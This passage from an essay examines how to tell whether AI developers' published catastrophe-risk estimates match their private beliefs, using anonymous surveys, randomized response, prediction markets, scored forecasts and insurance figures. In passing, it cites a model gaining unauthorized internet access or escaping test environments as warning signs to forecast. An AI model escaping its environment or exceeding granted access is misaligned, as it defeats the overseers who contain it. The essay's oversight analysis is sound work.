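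The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If there are six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step.

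### Why a frightened company might still race

One objection to these warnings is that the companies keep training stronger models. Amodei (2026) responds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that a careful leading company can influence the rest of the industry to adopt better practices. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

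Suppose Anthropic's leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they quit and a less careful rival takes the lead, but 15% if they stay in front. They would keep building despite the 15% risk. Leaders who thought the risk was 0.01% either way would also keep building, because it makes money. An outsider would see the same conduct in both cases.

The argument for racing works only if the company's participation doesn't make the race much more dangerous. If its presence speeds up everyone else and adds three percentage points to the risk, the chance of catastrophe is 18% if it stays in, which is still lower than the 20% if it quits. If it adds seven points, staying in raises the chance to 22%, and the company should quit. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's overall effect is good. Nobody outside the company can check that judgement, and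 a company interested only in profit would also stay in the race.

A company that races only because of its rivals should want a rule that slows everyone down, and should be willing to accept a stricter limit by law than it would adopt alone. Anthropic's position fits this, since Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days but has volunteered for 14 days. In September he had already called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman and Musk responded favorably.

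However, a company in the lead may also want to freeze the race for commercial reasons. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. A law that made every developer wait might keep the companies in the same order, but if it delayed only models that advanced the frontier, as under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the leader would lose time while its rivals caught up. A company that lobbied for the second kind of law while it was ahead would be harder to accuse of self-interest.

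### Forecasts of progress as a test of hype

The advertising charge partly depends on the claim that company leaders exaggerate what AI will be able to do. Those forecasts can be checked, unlike the leaders' estimates of catastrophe. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, expected far too little progress, as did the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

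Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

The experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the typical AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had noted that the vast majority of its forecasts fell "far short" of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A year later, the experts' caution seems to explain at least some of that difference, which had looked like evidence of hype.

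Other assessments are more favorable to the experts or less favorable to the leaders. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, and the best model scored 40.7%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks well-known predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But the site had settled only five forecasts by August, and it chose them from the "loudest" predictions. Its pass-or-fail grading also doesn't distinguish forecasts that come true a few months late from those that never do.

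Todd's results weaken the charge of hype but don't remove it entirely. People who took the leaders' forecasts roughly at face value would have done better than people who trusted superforecasters. However, the forecasts took up to three times as long as promised to come true, which is a sizeable error in the direction that attracts investors. The error could also be honest optimism, like that of the students who underestimated how long their theses would take. The leaders also had an advantage over other forecasters because they see new models before the public does.

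A good record of forecasting AI's abilities is much weaker evidence that the leaders' risk estimates are honest or accurate. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how likely AI is to become powerful enough to cause one, and how likely it would then be to do so. Suppose two leaders both think there is a 90% chance of superhuman AI within five years, but one thinks such a system would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 50%. Their overall estimates are 1.8% and 45%, yet Todd would give them the same score.

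Fast progress weakens one reason for dismissing the warnings, the belief that dangerous AI must be decades away. But abilities don't translate directly into effects on the world. Todd and most other forecasters badly underestimated how good the models would become, yet they correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

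## How a gap could be detected

Most of the evidence about AI developers comes from reports, lawsuits and remarks made for other purposes. It rarely includes a private judgement about exactly the same question as a published estimate. A regulator, an outside evaluator or the company itself could collect such judgements.

### A protocol

1. Fix the event, period and conditions in writing. For example, "one of the company's models contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people in the next 12 months, with current safeguards in place".
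2. Record the published estimate. If it is a word such as "low", ask the people who approved it which probabilities the word covers.
3. Measure private judgement separately, in a group named in advance, such as the safety staff or the executives who approved the report.
4. Compare the two, having decided beforehand how large a difference would matter.

The evaluator should collect employees' judgements before the company publishes its estimate, because employees who have read that the risk is "low" may repeat it. The employees also need to have seen the same evidence as the people who wrote the estimate. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that AI companies have some compartmentalization, so employees don't learn everything their company knows. The evaluator could survey only people with access to the relevant test results, or give everyone the same summary first.

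Measuring private judgement is the hardest step, because employees may worry about what their employer will do with the answers.

### Anonymous surveys

The simplest method is for an outside body to ask employees for a probability and promise not to show the company anyone's answer. After reviewing Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. These changes would help, but employees may not trust the promise of confidentiality, since in a small team someone's job and years of service may be enough to identify them.

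*Randomized response* protects employees even if their employer sees their answers. Each employee reads a question such as "Do you think the risk is higher than the company's published estimate?" and privately flips a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails.

About half the staff will say "yes" because of the coin. If 62% say "yes", the other 12 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the share of staff who think the risk is higher is 12 out of 50, or 24%. An employer who sees a "yes" can infer only a 39% chance (24 divided by 62) that the person thinks the risk is higher.

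This protection makes the results less precise. The 95% margin of error on the true share is

1.96 × 2 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / n)

where n is the number of people who answer. With 400 staff, the margin is about 10 percentage points, compared with about four for a direct question. With 16 staff it is nearly 50 points, which makes the survey useless. Surveying every employee of a 400-person company doesn't solve the problem, because the coins alone leave a margin of more than eight points.

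The method also measures how many people hold a view, not what probability they have in mind. To detect overstatement, the evaluator can ask half the staff whether the risk is lower than published, but with only 200 people in each half, the margin of error grows to about 13 points.

Randomized response has a mixed record. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, surveyed people who had voted and compared their answers with the official results in 19 counties, where about 65% of voters had opposed the amendment. On average, direct questions underestimated opposition by about 24 percentage points, while randomized response was off by only about four.

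There are reasons to be cautious about this success. When the interviewers asked about a practice coin toss, 65% of those who answered said it had landed on heads, so some had probably misreported the toss or never flipped a coin. The coin also made people say "yes", the socially acceptable answer, so anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" still revealed their vote. It isn't clear why people who hid their vote when asked directly would reveal it this way. In a company survey, the coin should force the answer that employees are afraid to give.

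In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) found that both direct questions and a method much like the coin flip missed most of the cheating in an online game. They offered participants $2 for correctly predicting the roll of a die and let them report for themselves whether they had been right. So many claimed to have won that about 25% must have cheated. When the researchers asked about cheating, both methods gave estimates below 5%.

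A variant called the *crosswise model* came closer, with an estimate of just over 15%. It asks people only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as one about a parent's birthday, are the same or different. But about one in ten honest players accidentally "admitted" cheating. Errors like these could make it look as if a tenth of a company's staff thought its published estimate was too low, even if none of them did. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the crosswise model against the charge that random answers explain its results.

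The failures may occur partly because innocent people don't want to say "yes" when it looks like a confession. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing that this worry could push estimates below those from direct questions, and sometimes below zero. The problem disappeared when the behavior was desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. An AI developer that praises employees for raising concerns might therefore get better answers, though some employees might exaggerate their worries.

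In a *list experiment*, staff report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. A random half see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "The risk is higher than the company's published estimate". If the averages are 2.10 and 2.34, about 24% agree with the extra statement. With 400 staff whose totals typically vary by about one, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, twice as wide as with the coin method. Anyone who reports a total of five reveals that they agree with the extra statement.

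In Mississippi, the list experiment was about 15 points off on average. *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2021) used official records to check what people in New Zealand and London said about voting in 2017. When asked directly, more than a quarter of nonvoters said they had voted. The list experiments did no better with nonvoters and appeared to count more voters as nonvoters. Overall, they were seven points less accurate than direct questions in New Zealand and eight points less accurate in London.

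Careless answers seem to be part of the cause. In London, the list experiment did worst among people who answered quickly and couldn't remember what was on the list. The usual checks had missed the problem. The list experiments' overall estimates of nonvoting were closer to the truth than those from direct questions, but only because they wrongly counted some voters as nonvoters.

A survey could also reward honest answers and ask people about their colleagues as well as themselves. John's *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* describes a survey of researchers that did both. For some practices, the estimated prevalence approached 100%, though there were no records to check the estimates against. Employees may find it easier to say that many colleagues think a risk estimate is too low than to say that they think so themselves.

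Given these results, an ordinary anonymous survey run by a trusted outsider is probably the best place to start. If it asks for a number, it can detect overstatement as easily as understatement. Surveying 400 people for half an hour each would take only 200 hours of work. A company could defeat the survey by choosing who takes part or by making clear which answer it wants.

### Internal prediction markets

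In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30%. Traders have a reason to be accurate because they lose money or points when they are wrong.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous third firm. A 2013 draft reports that Ford's market forecast weekly car sales with a squared error about 25% lower than the company expert's, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Google's and the third firm's markets also beat the experts who had helped set up the questions.

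Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, mainly about deadlines. Prices put the chance of a project finishing on time about 24 percentage points too high, after allowing for another pricing bias. Employees who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. They may have wanted to impress their managers or sincerely believed in the project. Mood also seems to have affected prices. When Google's share price rose 2%, prices for good outcomes were three to four points higher, though the effect soon faded. The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data, as more successful traders bet against it.

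If employees in a prediction market put the chance of an incident well above the published estimate despite this optimistic bias, that is strong evidence that the company is understating the risk. A market price below the published estimate is weaker evidence of overstatement, because optimism alone could explain it.

Google's employees were willing to bet against management, and one executive joked about the "lack of brown-nosing at this company". The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important project, and traders correctly expected it to keep failing.

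The Deep View's *Prediction markets* says that Google and Anthropic have both built internal prediction markets where employees bet fake money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Google had at least one earlier market, and Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) mentions that the company had recently started a new one. An AI developer could use the same software to ask about risk.

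A prediction market on human extinction wouldn't be useful, because no one who bet on extinction could collect. Even a bet on a smaller catastrophe might take decades to pay out. The questions would have to be about earlier warning signs, such as whether a model will gain unauthorized internet access by April, or whether outside evaluators will reject the next risk rating.

Prediction markets are cheap to run (Google's prizes cost only $10,000 a quarter), but managers can easily close them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it predicted trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. Managers can have legitimate reasons for restricting a market. Google excluded the goals most relevant to its share price because market prices on them could have given employees inside information about the stock.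 Anthropic now has public shareholders too, so it would face the same problem with a market on serious accidents.

Employees can also bet on public markets, which their managers can't close. The Information reports that four accounts made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting on when OpenAI would release a model, which added to suspicions that insiders were trading. Such bets could reveal what employees believe, but an outsider can't easily tell an insider from a lucky guesser. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies as scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

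### Forecasts published in advance

A developer could publish forecasts of near-term events, such as a security incident next quarter or a high score on a test of dangerous abilities. Employees could give an outside evaluator sealed forecasts of the same events, with a small prize based on a proper scoring rule to reward honesty. Comparing the sealed forecasts with the published ones could reveal a gap immediately, and the outcomes would later show which were more accurate.

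If there are enough outcomes, an evaluator can use them alone to tell whether published forecasts are badly calibrated. The table is for an evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of suspecting a company whose forecasts are accurate, and at least an 80% chance of catching one whose forecasts are wrong by the amount shown.

| Published chance of each event | True chance | Forecasts needed | Suspicious result |
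|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 27 | 4 or more events |
| 20% | 5% | 30 | 2 or fewer events |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 300 | 2 or more events |

Telling 5% from 20% therefore takes about 30 forecasts, whether the company understates or overstates the risk. A company that published ten forecasts a quarter would have enough within nine months. A stricter test, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of catching the error, would need about 70.

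These numbers assume that the events are independent, and many AI incidents won't be. A flaw that lets a model escape one test environment may let it escape several. If the 27 forecasts cover three models, with nine forecasts each, and any two outcomes for the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts provide only about as much information as five independent ones.

A company may also control which outcomes become public. Epoch AI found that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, partly because many thought developers would avoid reporting alarming scores. Developers were less reluctant than expected, but a company trying to protect a low estimate could still leave out bad results. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that developers highlight their successes and not their failures, and that different sources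 report very different amounts of damage from the same kinds of incident. Someone with access to internal records, such as an embedded assessor, should therefore decide whether each event happened.

Honest forecasts can look wrong if people act on them. After traders in Google's internal prediction market predicted that the company would again fail to fill an executive position, managers changed their plans and made the hire that quarter. An AI developer that forecasts a 20% chance of an incident and then prevents it shouldn't lose credit for the forecast.

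Such a scheme would need a few people to write the questions and judge the results. A company could most easily defeat it by giving honest estimates for the small events that are scored while slightly distorting its estimate for the catastrophe, which isn't scored.

### Figures with money at stake

German banks charged interest rates that suggested they didn't believe the risk estimates they gave their supervisor. AI developers also make decisions that depend on risk, such as how much insurance to buy and how much to spend on safeguards.

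Suppose a developer publishes a 0.1% annual chance of an accident that would cost it $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. If it willingly pays $10 million a year for full insurance, it may privately think the risk is higher. But it might also be paying extra to avoid ruin, and the price has to cover the insurer's costs and profit. If a developer publishes a 5% annual chance of the same accident, an expected loss of $50 million a year, but turns down full insurance for $10 million a year, it is probably overstating the risk or expecting someone else to pay for the damage.

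A developer's insurance application may be better evidence of its beliefs about risk than the price of the insurance, which mostly reflects what the insurer believes. A developer that plays down the danger to get a lower price risks the insurer refusing to pay after an accident.

Safety budgets allow a similar calculation. If a company spends $50 million a year on a safeguard that it expects to halve the chance of a $10 billion accident, the spending pays for itself only if the original chance was at least 1% a year. A published estimate of 0.01% would then look too low. But the company might have bought the safeguard to satisfy a regulator, or because it cares about the victims as well as its own losses. Planning figures may also be deliberately cautious, or measure something different from the published figure, as ExxonMobil's internal carbon costs did.

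A company's financial decisions are a poor guide to its beliefs about the largest risks, because it can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion has the same financial stake in an accident that costs $100 billion as in one that kills everyone. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, so there may be no insurance price to check for such risks.

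Companies can defeat this method by going without insurance or by not writing down the probabilities behind their budgets. Faking the figures costs more, because a developer that buys too little insurance to match a low published estimate has to cover the uninsured losses itself. The check takes little work because the figures already exist, but outsiders rarely see them. Whistleblower law might protect an employee who reported a suspicious figure to the authorities, but the safety staff covered by California's law may never see the company's insurance application. Embedded assessors would need access to the finance department as well as the models.
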